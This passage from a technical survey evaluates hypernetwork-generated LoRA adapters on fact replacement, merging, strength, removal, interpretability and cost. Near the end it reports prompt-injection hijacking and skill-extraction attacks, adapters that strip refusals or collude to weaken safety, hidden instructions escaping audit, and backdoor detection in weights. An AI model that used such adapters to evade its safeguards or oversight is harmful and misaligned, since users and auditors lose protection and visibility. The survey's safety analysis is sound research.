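The adapter scores higher than the prompted model in every row, but paraphrasing lowered its ALFWorld score by 6.4 points (nine of 140 tasks) and the prompted model's by only 2.2 (three tasks). On Search-QA, paraphrasing shrank the adapter's lead from 3.0 points to 0.8. Luck may explain some of the adapter's drop on ALFWorld, since its starting score of 74.3 was the best result from nine adapter strengths tried on those tasks. Removing the formatting and adding noise each hurt the prompted model more than the adapter on ALFWorld.

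A test should also ask about each fact in more than one way. Cheng and colleagues asked about each of 72 false facts in two or three wordings. With the Doc-to-LoRA adapter, the model gave the document's answer to every wording for 32 facts, to some wordings for 14, and to none for 26. A test with one question per fact would have counted many of those 14 as successes.

### A new task and a new kind of text

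A text for a task absent from meta-training is a harder test than a paraphrase of a training text. *LatentSkill* ran this harder test on WebShop, using a hypernetwork trained without WebShop records to generate adapters from written shopping skills. The score is WebShop's own reward multiplied by 100, not the share of tasks completed.

| Method | WebShop score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 |
| Skill in the prompt | 6.7 |
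| Adapter, after training on skill documents only | 18.5 |
| Adapter, after the full training | 23.9 |

The adapter more than doubled the base model's score. Its advantage over the prompt means little, because the prompt made the model worse. It is unclear how much the shopping advice contributed to the gain. The full training used records of an agent working in ALFWorld and Search-QA, so any adapter from this hypernetwork might help a model choose valid actions. Testing an adapter generated from a household skill on WebShop would show whether the shopping advice mattered. If that adapter also scored around 20, the hypernetwork would have taught the model to act as an agent but not to follow the new procedure.

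Charakorn and colleagues went further with Doc-to-LoRA, which they had trained only to generate adapters from passages. They swapped the roles of passage and question in SQuAD, so the hypernetwork received the question and the base model had the passage in its prompt.

| Setting | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question in the prompt | 0.886 | 0.876 |
| Passage in the adapter, question in the prompt | 0.740 | 0.720 |
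| Question in the adapter, passage in the prompt | 0.587 | 0.044 |
| Question in the prompt, no passage | 0.185 | 0.205 |

If the correct answer has three words, a 40-word output that includes two of them has a recall of 0.67 but a precision of 0.05. The swapped setting therefore produced long outputs that often contained the answer, although the question came with an instruction to output only the answer.

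A model that just recited the passage would score much the same way, with high recall and very low precision. The comparison with 0.185 does not rule this out, because the model in that row has no passage to recite. A fairer baseline would be an adapter generated from a different question about the same passage. But the published examples suggest that the question had some influence. When asked through the adapter how many Muslims came to fight in Afghanistan, the model quoted only the phrase with the figure of 16,000 to 35,000.

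The swapped test also shows differences that the ordinary SQuAD score does not. Recall on the swapped test rose from 0.385 halfway through training to 0.587 at the end, while the ordinary score barely moved. A hypernetwork trained to predict the chosen words reached only 0.235 at the halfway point.

### Unrelated requests

An adapter should not change the model's answers on subjects unrelated to the text it was generated from. To test this, the engineer leaves the adapter applied and asks the model about other subjects. The right comparison is the base model with the same text in its prompt, since irrelevant text can distract a prompted model too.

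Charakorn and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the model SQuAD questions without their passages, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. They repeated the test with a book chapter of about 4,000 tokens. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Assistant sentence | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 0.201 | 0.175 |
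| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.096 | 0.126 |
| Context distillation for each text, 10 questions | 0.211 | 0.203 |

The adapter that the hypernetwork generated from a sentence with almost no content halved the score. Ordinary context distillation put the same texts into adapters without lowering the score, so the damage comes from the hypernetwork and not from storing text in weights.

The suspected cause is that every question in the training data was about the text, so the student was never penalised for treating all later questions as if they were too. Charakorn and colleagues suggest adding irrelevant questions to the training data, but they haven't tested this. The teacher, with the assistant sentence in its prompt, would still answer a question about the Super Bowl from its own knowledge, and the student would have to match that answer. C3PO uses out-of-scope requests for a similar purpose when training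 on single corrections, which is some reason to expect the remedy to work.

The overlap score cannot distinguish wrong answers from wordy ones, and long answers were a problem for Doc-to-LoRA in Zhong and colleagues' comparison. Anyone who repeats the test should report recall and precision separately and use questions the base model normally gets right.

Other tests of unrelated ability showed less damage. Cheng and colleagues generated adapters from three documents and tested the adapted models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 200 school mathematics problems. With Gemma 2 2B, TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 31.5% to 28.0%, while mathematics accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.5%. With Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA accuracy rose slightly and mathematics accuracy fell by about two points. Differences of this size could be noise, but one kind of test is evidently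 not enough to show that an adapter is harmless.

They also tried a gate that uses the adapter only if the request and the document share a word of at least four letters. Mathematics problems rarely pass the gate, so the base model usually answers them without the adapter. The gate wrongly blocks "What did WHO ban?" when the document says "World Health Organization", and it blocked three of 20 such reworded questions until they added a list of abbreviations. It would not work for a formatting rule, because the rule should also apply to requests like "Can I freeze cooked rice?", which share no words with it.

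The problem grows when several adapters are active. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026), which evaluates Doc-to-LoRA as a memory for user information, reports that accuracy collapses when the software sums the adapters of several documents. A model with the documents in its prompt can give the irrelevant ones little attention, but summed adapters all apply to every request.

### Facts the model already knows

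A document sometimes has to replace a fact, such as an old price or a superseded rule. To test this, the engineer varies how strongly the base model has learned the old fact. Failure is easy to recognise because the model keeps giving its old answer.

Cheng and colleagues explain this failure by the size of the update. Before a model picks a word, it gives each candidate a score. Suppose a document says that the capital of France has moved to Lyon, and the base model scores "Paris" at 12 and "Lyon" at 5. The prior margin is 7. An adapter that adds 4 to "Lyon" and takes 1 from "Paris" has an adapter margin of 5. The new scores are 11 and 9, and the model still answers "Paris". If the base model had been less sure, with scores of 6 and 5, the same adapter would have been strong enough. The document wins only if

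adapter margin > prior margin

The training data included no special examples of texts that contradict the base model, so training did not teach the hypernetwork to generate larger updates for them.

To test the account, they wrote 245 questions about invented facts and 194 about documents that contradict real facts. They sorted the contradictions by hand into light (the host of a future Olympics), medium (the speed of light) and deep (the formula for water). The table shows the percentage of Gemma 2 2B's answers that agree with the document.

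| Method | Invented facts | Light | Medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 97.6 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 96.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Most active quarter of layers × 1.75 | 95.5 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Stronger boost if the base model sounds confident | 97.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |

The decline from light to deep is weak evidence by itself, because each group has fewer than 70 questions. The pattern is much clearer when the questions are grouped by the base model's probability for the true answer instead of by hand. The adapter succeeded 68% of the time in the quarter of questions where that probability was lowest, and 16% of the time in the quarter where it was highest.

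In what Cheng and colleagues describe as their strongest test, they measured both margins on all 194 questions, and the inequality predicted the winner every time. This result was guaranteed, because they define the adapter margin as the difference between the scores with and without the adapter, so adding it to the old scores always gives the new ones. The measurements also contradict the paper's statement that the adapter margin is roughly constant, since its standard deviation was 1.6 times its mean. But the account requires only the weaker claim that adapters are not systematically larger for firmly held facts.

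Enlarging the adapters is a better test, and it raised the success rate, though the gain depended on which layers were enlarged. On 30 deep contradictions, enlarging the adapters in the most active quarter of layers raised success from 23% to 43%. Enlarging a random quarter raised it to 31%, and enlarging the least active quarter did not raise it. Qwen3-4B's adapters were about a quarter as large as Gemma's by the same measure and succeeded on only 35.6% of the contradictions. Tripling them in the most active quarter of layers raised this to 74.7%.

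The boost reduces accuracy on unrelated questions. Its stronger form lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA accuracy to 20.2%, compared with 28.0% for the ordinary adapter. The confidence check provides little protection because it triggers the boost on almost every question.

Prompting can work better than the table shows. When the prompt also included an instruction to trust the document over prior knowledge, Gemma gave the document's answer to 99.2% of the medium and deep questions, compared with 76.9% for the best adapter method. Without that instruction, Mistral 7B gave the document's answer on 98.3% of 60 contradictions.

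How often an ordinary adapter fails depends heavily on which facts are tested. It succeeded on 92.8% of 500 questions from CounterFact, an established collection of false replacements for real facts, a result Cheng and colleagues attribute to weak priors. On their own 40 questions in the same style, it succeeded on 42.5%. An engineer should therefore record the base model's probability for each old answer, because a well-known fact is not necessarily hard to replace.

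### Facts that disagree or have to work together

The prompt may contradict both the adapter and the base model's original knowledge. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, tested this with *SHINE* and Qwen3-8B. For each of 3,268 facts that the base model knew, they wrote two false versions, one for the prompt and one for the adapter. The model followed the prompt in 57.1% of cases, the adapter in 27.2% and its original knowledge in 8.8%. The remaining answers matched none of the three. The base model had been most confident about the facts it kept, which fits the margin-based explanation.

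They then swapped the two false versions to test whether their content had decided the outcome. Where the model had first followed the prompt, it did so again in 70.7% of cases, even though the prompt now contained the other version. Where it had first followed the adapter, it followed the adapter again in 46.3% of cases and followed the same version as before, now in the prompt, in 40.3%. Position therefore mattered more than content overall, but content also mattered substantially in the cases where the model had first followed the adapter.

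A malicious prompt can also override an adapter. In *LatentSkill*, a prompt attack that tried to hijack the agent's instructions cut the ALFWorld success rate from 74.3% to 38.6% when the skill was in an adapter, and from 52.9% to 8.6% when the skill was in the prompt. The adapter offered some protection, but its success rate still fell by almost half.

Even when the adapter and the prompt agree, the model may be unable to combine facts from the two. Zheng and colleagues test this with two-step questions, putting one of the needed facts in the adapter and the other in the prompt. For example, one fact might be that Ada works for Norvel, and the other that Norvel has its office in Tarn. The model would then have to name the town where Ada's employer has its office.

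A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the chain, because Tarn may be the only town in the material. The test therefore adds a second chain with the same relations, in which Ben works for Quist and Quist has its office in Lodd. A model that just looks for a town will now pick Lodd as often as Tarn. The table gives the percentage of answers, averaged over questions about both chains when there are two.

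| First fact | Second fact | Right, one chain | Right, two chains | Other chain's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.1 | 81.3 | 4.8 |
| Prompt | Base model | 83.0 | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3 | 14.7 | 3.9 |

The model did well on questions that combined a step from the base model with one from the prompt. When the steps came from the adapter and the prompt, its apparent success rate of 96.4% dropped to 1.7% once there was a second chain. When they came from the adapter and the base model, it nearly always stopped after the first step and answered "Norvel". It did no better on three-step questions that used all three sources. With one chain, it reached the right answer 22–68% of the time, but with two, it chose each of the two final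 answers about equally often.

Cheng and colleagues report 68.0% for Doc-to-LoRA on 50 questions meant to require combining a document with existing knowledge. One sample document describes NordFjord as a Finnish company, and its question is what currency Finland uses. The base model can answer that without the document, so the score may be weak evidence that Doc-to-LoRA combines facts. Running the base model alone on such questions would show how many it can answer without the document.

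### A minimal suite for the formatting rule

For the rule from the opening example, a short script can check that exactly one sentence comes before the first numbered item. Someone still has to read that sentence, because "Here is what to do" would pass the check without answering anything.

A hundred requests per test is a reasonable start. A success rate near 50% then has a standard error of five points, so a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. The requests should ask for instructions, except in the tests of unrelated and contrary requests.

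| Test | What to change | Compare with | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong text | Generate adapters from a random string and from "Answer in one paragraph" | The right adapter and the base model | Numbered lists appear about as often as with the right adapter |
| One changed detail | Replace "numbered list" with "bullet points" in the rule | The same change in the prompt | The steps still have numbers |
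| Rewording | Write the rule in five other ways, one of which mentions the list first | The same five versions in the prompt | Success varies much more than with the prompt |
| New kind of text | Turn the rule into a complaint: "Loose paragraphs again! I wanted one sentence, then numbered steps." | The complaint in the prompt | The model apologises or goes back to paragraphs |
| Unrelated requests | Ask for facts, translations, opinions and code | The base model without the rule | Lists appear where there are no steps, or more facts are wrong |
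| Old habits | Ask for recipes and other things that the base model formats in its own way | The rule in the prompt | The old format survives where the base model's habit is strongest |
| Contrary request | Add "in one paragraph, please" to each request | The same request with the rule in the prompt | The model writes a list anyway |
| Combination | Put manuals for two machines in the prompt and ask about one | The rule and the manuals in the prompt | Steps are missing or belong to the other machine |

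The wrong-text test should come first. If an adapter generated from a random string makes the model write numbered lists as often as one generated from the rule, the hypernetwork has learned to produce that effect regardless of the text, and testing reworded versions of the rule will add no information.

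## Adjusting, combining and removing adapters

A user may still want to change an adapter that passes these tests. They may find the formatting rule too rigid, want to add a second rule, or want to go back to loose paragraphs. If the rule is a sentence in a prompt, they can soften it, add to it, delete it or read it. It is less obvious whether they can make an adapter's effect stronger or weaker, combine the adapter with others, undo its effect, or find out what it contains.

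### Turning the strength up and down

The strength coefficient α appears to control how strongly an adapter affects the model, and researchers have used it this way for some time. *To be or not to be?* (2023) distils a prompt into an adapter, then scales the adapter to adjust the prompt's influence.

*LatentSkill* tests nine values of α on ALFWorld's household tasks. At α = 0 the base model runs without the adapter, and at α = 1 it uses the adapter exactly as the hypernetwork generated it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

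| α | Seen split | Unseen split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| 0.1 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| 0.2 | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| 0.3 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| 0.6 | 74.3 | 69.4 |
| 0.8 | 70.0 | 65.7 |
| 1.0 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| 1.2 | 22.9 | 8.2 |

The best setting is below full strength, and increasing the strength 20% beyond full makes the agent perform far worse than it does with no adapter. The update to each matrix grows in proportion to α, but behaviour need not, because every layer also receives inputs that earlier layers have shifted. It is safer to start with a low α and raise it in small steps.

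The best strength also varies by task. On both splits, the agent did best at 0.3 on tasks that involve heating an object and at 0.8 on tasks that involve cleaning one. At 0.6, it solved 10 of the 23 unseen heating tasks, compared with 15 at 0.3 and 11 with no adapter. Tasks with one object to move and tasks with two use the same skill text, yet on the unseen split the best strength was 0.6 for one object and 0.8 for two. The best strength therefore seems to depend on the request as well as the text, although with so few tasks of each type, some of these differences are probably chance.

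The headline scores of 74.3 and 69.4 both come from α = 0.6, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose that value. It is the best of the nine values tested on the seen split but not on the unseen one, so they did not pick the best value separately for each split. If they chose it on the seen tasks, only the unseen score is a fair test. At α = 1, which requires no tuning, the adapter still beats the base model with the skill in its prompt, by 10.7 points on the seen split and 5.2 on the unseen one. An engineer should choose α on one set of requests and report results on another.

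Applying an adapter at half strength has a clear meaning if the adapter teaches a tone, but not if it teaches a format such as "one sentence, then a numbered list". A weakened format adapter might just produce lists in fewer answers.

The software can also apply the adapter to only part of the network. At α = 1, *LatentSkill* applied it to only two of the seven matrix types, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix in each layer. Success was 59.3% on the seen split and 63.4% on the unseen split, about the same as with the whole adapter. Applying it to all seven types, but only in the last six of the 36 layers, gave 47.1% and 50.0%, hardly better than the base model.

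Adding a short text to the prompt is another way to adjust an adapter. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) trained an adapter on expert ALFWorld games, and an agent using it won 81.3% of new games. Adding a 148-word skill to the prompt raised this to 85.8%, but an 847-word skill lowered it to 71.6%. The adapter was trained without any such text in the prompt, and Swadha, Shekar and colleagues suggest that a long skill makes the prompt too different from what the model saw in training.

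### Adding two adapters

Doc-to-LoRA joins the chunks of a document by adding their updates, and an engineer can add the adapters of two separate instructions in the same way. But the sum contains whatever they share twice. Suppose that one adapter is S + L and the other is S + P, where S is the shared part:

(S + L) + (S + P) = 2S + L + P

Halving the sum brings S back to its normal strength but leaves L and P at half of theirs, so neither the full sum nor the halved one gives S + L + P.

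This hardly matters for adapters from separate training runs, because they share almost nothing. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters for 500 different SQuAD passages. The average cosine similarity was below 0.03 for adapters trained by gradient descent, but 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.89 for *SHINE*. Swadha and colleagues found a similarity of 0.88 for adapters from *LatentSkill*'s hypernetwork, which has the same architecture as *SHINE*. When they subtracted the average adapter from each one, only 11.6% of the energy (the sum of the squared weights) remained.

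If N adapters, treated as vectors of weights, have equal length and an average cosine similarity of c, their sum is √(N + N(N − 1)c) times as long as one of them. For two adapters with c = 0.88, that is 1.94 times. An agent that breaks down at 1.2 times the normal strength will probably also break down at this one, and *SHINE* did in tests by Yang and colleagues. The base model's F1 score was 56.8 with only the adapter for the right passage. It fell to 12.2 when the software added together the adapters for two passages, and to 0.0 with five.

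*LatentSkill* tries to avoid the double counting by splitting the texts into parts. Its skills for examining an object under a lamp (Look) and for finding and moving an object (Pick) contain the same general advice and list of mistakes to avoid. Component merging generates a separate adapter for each part and adds the common parts only once. Direct merging combines the two complete adapters, and text merging gives both texts to the hypernetwork together. *LatentSkill* tests all three methods on ALFWorld's 31 Look tasks.

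| Method | Seen split | Unseen split |
|---|---|---|
| Look adapter only | 8 of 13 | 13 of 18 |
| Pick adapter only | 8 of 13 | 11 of 18 |
| Direct merging | 9 of 13 | 11 of 18 |
| Text merging | 8 of 13 | 11 of 18 |
| Component merging | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

In one task, the agent had to examine a CD that lay on a shelf. With the Look adapter, it kept returning to the desk and drawers and never searched the shelves in 50 steps. With component merging, it finished in 17 steps, apparently because the Pick part contributed a more systematic search. In another task, the agent with direct merging identified a suitable keychain twice but never picked it up, which the researchers attribute to the doubled general advice.

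Component merging solved four more tasks than the Look adapter and, according to the paper, lost none of that adapter's successes. If the two were equally good, all four differences would favor the same one by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence, and it covers only one pair of skills. The Look adapter's scores here match its scores at α = 1 in the strength experiment. At α = 0.5, the same adapter solved 12 of 13 and 14 of 18 without any merging, one task more than component merging. Although α = 0.5 is the best value in hindsight, the result shows that weakening one adapter can help as much as adding another.

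The explanation for direct merging is also doubtful. At α = 1.2 the Look adapter solved only one of the 31 tasks, so a plain sum of two full-strength adapters should have failed almost everywhere. The sum was presumably scaled down. If so, the problem may have been that L and P were too weak, not that S was too strong.

### Merging before there are any weights

Yang and colleagues combine documents earlier, before the hypernetwork produces an adapter. Doc-to-LoRA and *SHINE* both turn a document into intermediate vectors, or latents, before they produce A and B. Latent Merger averages the latents of several documents, and a small transformer adds a learned correction to the average. The hypernetwork's unchanged last stage then turns the result into one adapter, which has the usual rank however many documents are combined.

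Training uses groups of two to five SQuAD passages with a question about each. The teacher is the base model with the adapter for the passage the question is about, the student is the base model with the merged adapter, and the loss is the KL divergence between their output distributions. Training updates only the small transformer. The table shows F1 scores on new SQuAD passages for groups of two, five and ten.

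| Method | Doc-to-LoRA, 2 | 5 | 10 | *SHINE*, 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of adapters | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of adapters | 24.1 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 24.7 |
| Average, compressed to the original rank | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Average of latents | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

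Latent Merger has the highest score in every column, and its lead is clearest with *SHINE* and five or more passages. Averaging the latents without the learned correction is often no better than averaging the adapters. The adapter average looks suspicious for two Doc-to-LoRA passages, because it scores 24.1 at full rank but 48.5 after compression, which can only discard information. The software may have scaled the larger adapters incorrectly, and the same problem may have affected the sums for Doc-to-LoRA.

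A separate adapter for each passage scores 66.8 with Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 with *SHINE*. Even with the best method, merging ten passages lowers the score by about two thirds for Doc-to-LoRA and nearly half for *SHINE*. In a further test with 50 passages, Doc-to-LoRA's merged adapter scored 13.0, barely above the base model's 10.6 without any passage.

Merging should be most useful for questions that need two documents at once. The trained merger and plain averaging of latents both reached 36.0% accuracy on such questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. Accuracy rose to 42.0% when the training data included such questions and the teacher read both documents. Merging remains untested on documents that conflict with each other.

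### One small adapter for each fact

The alternative to merging everything is to select what a question needs. Diao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-Atom*, have a language model split a document into "atoms", self-contained statements such as one fact or one step of a process. The hypernetwork generates a small adapter for each atom, along with a key, a vector that serves as an index entry. When a question arrives, a router compares it with the keys, selects the closest atoms and gives them weights wᵢ that sum to 1. The combined adapter has

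A = Σ wᵢAᵢ and B = Σ wᵢBᵢ

This differs from adding the updates themselves. With two atoms of equal weight, the product is

BA = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

and the two middle terms belong to neither atom. When Yang and colleagues averaged the factors of ordinary Doc-to-LoRA adapters in this way, the score for five passages was only 19.8. The hypernetwork of Diao and colleagues trains with this operation in place, so it can learn factors that mix with less damage.

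They report average F1 scores over 13 sets of questions:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, published version | 37.9 | 18.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained on the same documents | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained on the atoms | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| *Doc-to-Atom* | 38.0 | 35.7 |

On Gemma, *Doc-to-Atom* leads the published Doc-to-LoRA by less than a tenth of a point, a respectable result given that the published version had far more training data. The published version did much better on short passages, scoring 73.2 against 59.7 on SQuAD, while *Doc-to-Atom* did better on most of the long documents. *Doc-to-Atom* has a clear lead on Qwen3, but it is well behind the prompted model on both Gemma and Qwen3.

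Selection helps most when a question has nothing to do with the document. Diao and colleagues trained the router on questions that mention a document's subject but that the document cannot answer, and penalised any adapter it assembled for them. In the test, the model had to reply "unanswerable" to unrelated questions. With Gemma and SQuAD documents, *Doc-to-Atom* scored 85.3 and the published Doc-to-LoRA scored 7.6. With Qwen3, the gap was smaller, at 54.1 to 42.6. Because only refusals counted as correct for these questions, the test doesn't show whether the model would still answer an unrelated question, such as one about the Super Bowl, from its own knowledge, which Doc-to-LoRA often failed to do.

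A router, like the word-matching gate described earlier, suits facts better than standing instructions. An engineer would have to keep the formatting rule's adapter on permanently and let the router choose only among the adapters for facts.

### Undoing the change

As long as A and B remain separate files, removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. The software stops adding A and B, and the base model's own weights never changed.

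Removing an adapter is less certain once it has been merged into the weights. Subtracting αBA restores the old weights only up to rounding error, because computers store each weight with a limited number of digits. In an exaggerated example with three significant digits, 0.0456 + 0.987 becomes 1.03, and subtracting 0.987 gives 0.043. The provider should therefore keep a copy of the original weights. If someone has trained the merged model further, subtraction won't restore the base model, because the changes from that training remain.

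An adapter's behaviour can also pass to another model through the answers used to train it. For example, a company might train its next model on an assistant's conversations. If the assistant had an adapter at the time, this amounts to context distillation with the adapter in place of the text. The new model learns some of the behaviour in its own weights, so it can't be removed by detaching an adapter.

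How to remove one document from a combined adapter depends on how the adapters were combined. If the software joined them along the rank dimension, it can drop the rows and columns that came from that document. With *Doc-to-Atom*, deleting an atom should be enough, though Diao and colleagues do not report testing this. An adapter from Latent Merger has no separate parts, so the engineer has to merge the remaining documents again. Yang and colleagues warn that merging may make it harder to trace information to its source or remove it selectively.

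For these reasons, whoever generates an adapter should keep the source text with it, along with α and the exact versions of the base model and hypernetwork. An engineer can edit the text by hand, which isn't possible with an adapter of 3.4 million numbers. The text also works with other models. Swadha and colleagues had an agent watch Qwen2.5-7B play ALFWorld with and without an adapter, then write down a skill. The adapter does not fit Llama-3.1-8B, but the written skill raised that model's success rate from 5.2% to 54.5%. Part of the gain came simply from teaching Llama to write valid commands.

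### Reading an adapter's contents

*LatentSkill* plots each generated adapter as a point, with similar adapters close together. The adapters for household skills form one cluster and those for search skills form another. The average cosine similarity is 0.98 within a cluster and 0.91 between the two. Adapters for coding, finance and writing skills also form clusters, although the second training stage did not cover those skills.

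Such a map shows that texts on similar subjects produce similar weights, but not what instructions each text contains. Two refund procedures that differ only in whether the agent must ask before paying would probably appear at nearly the same point.

Swadha and colleagues tested whether a skill can be identified from an adapter's weights and whether its text can be recovered from them. A network that saw only the weights picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. Another network, trained to turn the weights into text, got only about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens from them. The documents it wrote contained 22.7% of the original's key instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so it was producing what such documents usually contain.

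Running the adapter worked much better. It was attached to the base model, a second small adapter was trained on top, and the combined model was asked to write the skill document. The result depended on how the first adapter had been trained.

| Origin of the adapter | Instructions recovered, % |
|---|---|
| *LatentSkill*'s hypernetwork, trained to store documents | 43.7 |
| The same hypernetwork, after training on agent tasks | 38.7 |
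| Gradient descent on reciting the document, rank 64 | 92.0 |
| Context distillation, rank 64 (other skills) | 1.1–1.9 |

In the first row, the writer also received words and instructions inferred from the weights. With another skill's adapter attached, the first two figures fell to 1.3% and 1.5%, so the content came from the adapter. A more lenient judge put the same two figures at about 60%. But the original document did not support 39% of the claims in the recovered documents, and a reader without the original cannot tell which ones.

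The last row matters most for anyone who uses context distillation. At rank 64, the adapters in that row gave the base model 47% of the benefit of having the skill in its prompt, but documents recovered from them gave almost no benefit. The adapters had been trained only to produce answers shaped by the text, not the text itself. A writer trained on such adapters recovered about 7%.

For adapters of this kind, Swadha and colleagues used an agent that runs the base model with and without the adapter and looks for differences. They trained two ALFWorld adapters with an arbitrary habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. In 10 of 12 sessions, the skill the agent wrote included the right habit. For an ordinary ALFWorld adapter, however, an agent without access to the adapter wrote equally good skills when it got feedback on its success. A sensible recovered skill may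 therefore come from the agent's own competence rather than from the adapter. The comparison could also easily miss a habit that appears only in rare situations.

Other work aims for labels or short answers. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) first converts A and B to a standard form, so that different factorisations of the same update look alike, and then predicts an adapter's attributes and performance. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own changes, such as what topic it was trained on. *LoRAcles* feeds adapter weights to a language model that answers questions about them, and reports the best results so far on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. Answers like these may give an auditor enough information, but only if someone thinks of the right question.

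### Who can read the instructions

Moving instructions out of the prompt offers some protection against attacks, as in the earlier ALFWorld hijacking test (38.6% task success with the adapter, 8.6% with the prompt). On Search-QA, the same attack in *LatentSkill* reduced accuracy from 32.6% to 23.5% with the skill in the prompt, but only from 35.6% to 34.0% with the adapter. The adapter's training on agent records may explain part of this, since it could make the agent stick to its task whatever the prompt contains.

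A second attack asked the model to reveal the skill. Under this attack, the agent completed 48.6% of ALFWorld tasks with the skill in the prompt and 70.0% with the adapter. These figures do not measure how much of the skill it revealed. With the adapter, the text is no longer in the prompt for the model to copy, but the first stage of training taught the model to reproduce the document on request. Swadha and colleagues recovered about two fifths of the instructions from such adapters and warn that releasing only the weights does not keep a skill private.

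The same change makes supervision harder. An auditor can read a prompt before the model runs, but an adapter that hides a company's refund procedure from customers also hides it from the auditor, along with any instruction that should not be there. None of the hypernetwork training objectives described so far would filter out harmful text.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on harmless specialist data can produce adapters that remove a model's refusals. Across seven base models, harmful requests succeeded 69.8% of the time with such adapters, compared with 1.4% when the training data also included safety examples. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters can also weaken a model's safety when combined, and that a check of their weights did not clearly separate them from harmless ones. Both studies concern trained adapters, but their results are a reason to test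 refusals after generating or combining adapters too.

Automatic inspection of weights cannot yet replace reading the text. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the raw weights of tiny networks and flag backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The model caught 94% of one common type but also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had that type of backdoor, it would find about nine of them and wrongly flag 198 clean ones. The networks had only about 2,000 parameters, fewer than there are in one row of A and one column of B in an adapter for Mistral 7B's query matrix.

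An auditor can check where a generated adapter came from by regenerating it, which usually isn't possible with a trained adapter. A hypernetwork is a fixed function, so an auditor who has the source text and the same hypernetwork can generate the adapter again and compare the weights. If they match, apart from rounding, the auditor knows which text the adapter came from and can read that text instead of the weights.

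## Working out what it costs

An auditor can regenerate an adapter in a fraction of a second because someone has already paid for meta-training. Whether that payment is worthwhile depends on how many texts the hypernetwork will convert and how often people will use each one. An engineer should keep four costs apart:

- meta-training the hypernetwork, once for each base model
- making one adapter from one text
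- storing the adapter
- answering each query with it

Anyone who downloads a published hypernetwork that fits their base model and their kind of text avoids the first cost.

### The break-even point

Let M be the cost of meta-training and g the cost of generating one adapter. Let p be the cost of answering a query with the text in the prompt, and a the cost with the adapter loaded. All four need the same unit, such as GPU-seconds. For N texts with n queries each, the hypernetwork costs M + N(g + na) in total and prompting costs Nnp. The hypernetwork is cheaper if

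N(n(p − a) − g) > M

Suppose M is a million GPU-seconds, g is 1 GPU-second and each query saves 0.01 GPU-seconds. A text with 1,000 queries then saves 10 − 1 = 9 GPU-seconds, so it takes about 111,000 such texts to recover M. With 100 or fewer queries per text, the savings don't exceed g, so M is never recovered, however many texts there are.

Ordinary context distillation also produces an adapter, so the cost per query is the same and drops out. If distilling one text costs d, the hypernetwork is cheaper if

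N(d − g) > M

Both formulas leave out storage and assume equally good answers, which the methods often don't give.

Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction for *SHINE*. They treat generating or fine-tuning an adapter as one-time work spread over later queries, and they treat prompting as having no such work. That is right only if the software processes the prompt from scratch for every query. If it saves the KV cache, the work of processing the prompt is also spread over later queries, and p falls almost to a.

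### Text-to-LoRA's saving per query

For Text-to-LoRA, Charakorn and colleagues estimate 4.18 TFLOPs (trillion arithmetic operations) per query with three worked examples in the prompt, and 0.86 with a generated adapter. Their formula for one layer is

24SH² + 4HS²

where S is the number of input tokens and H is the width of the model. The first term covers the weight matrices and the second covers attention between tokens. Mistral 7B has 32 layers and H = 4,096. The examples take about 256 tokens and the question 64, so S is 320 with the examples and 64 without them. The 0.86 also includes 0.03 for encoding the task description with the embedding model. The hypernetwork itself adds almost nothing.

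But the hypernetwork receives a 48-token description instead of those examples, so the matching baseline puts the same description in the prompt. With S = 48 + 64 = 112, the formula gives 1.45 TFLOPs, and the saving shrinks from a factor of 4.9 to 1.7.

Prompt caching removes most of the remaining difference. If the software has saved the description's keys and values, it processes only the question's 64 tokens, which still attend to all 112 tokens. The attention term becomes 4H × 64 × 112, and the total is almost the same as with a stored adapter.

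| Set-up | TFLOPs per query |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 4.177 |
| Description in the prompt | 1.450 |
| Adapter, generated anew for each query | 0.856 |
| Examples in the prompt, cached | 0.835 |
| Description in the prompt, cached | 0.828 |
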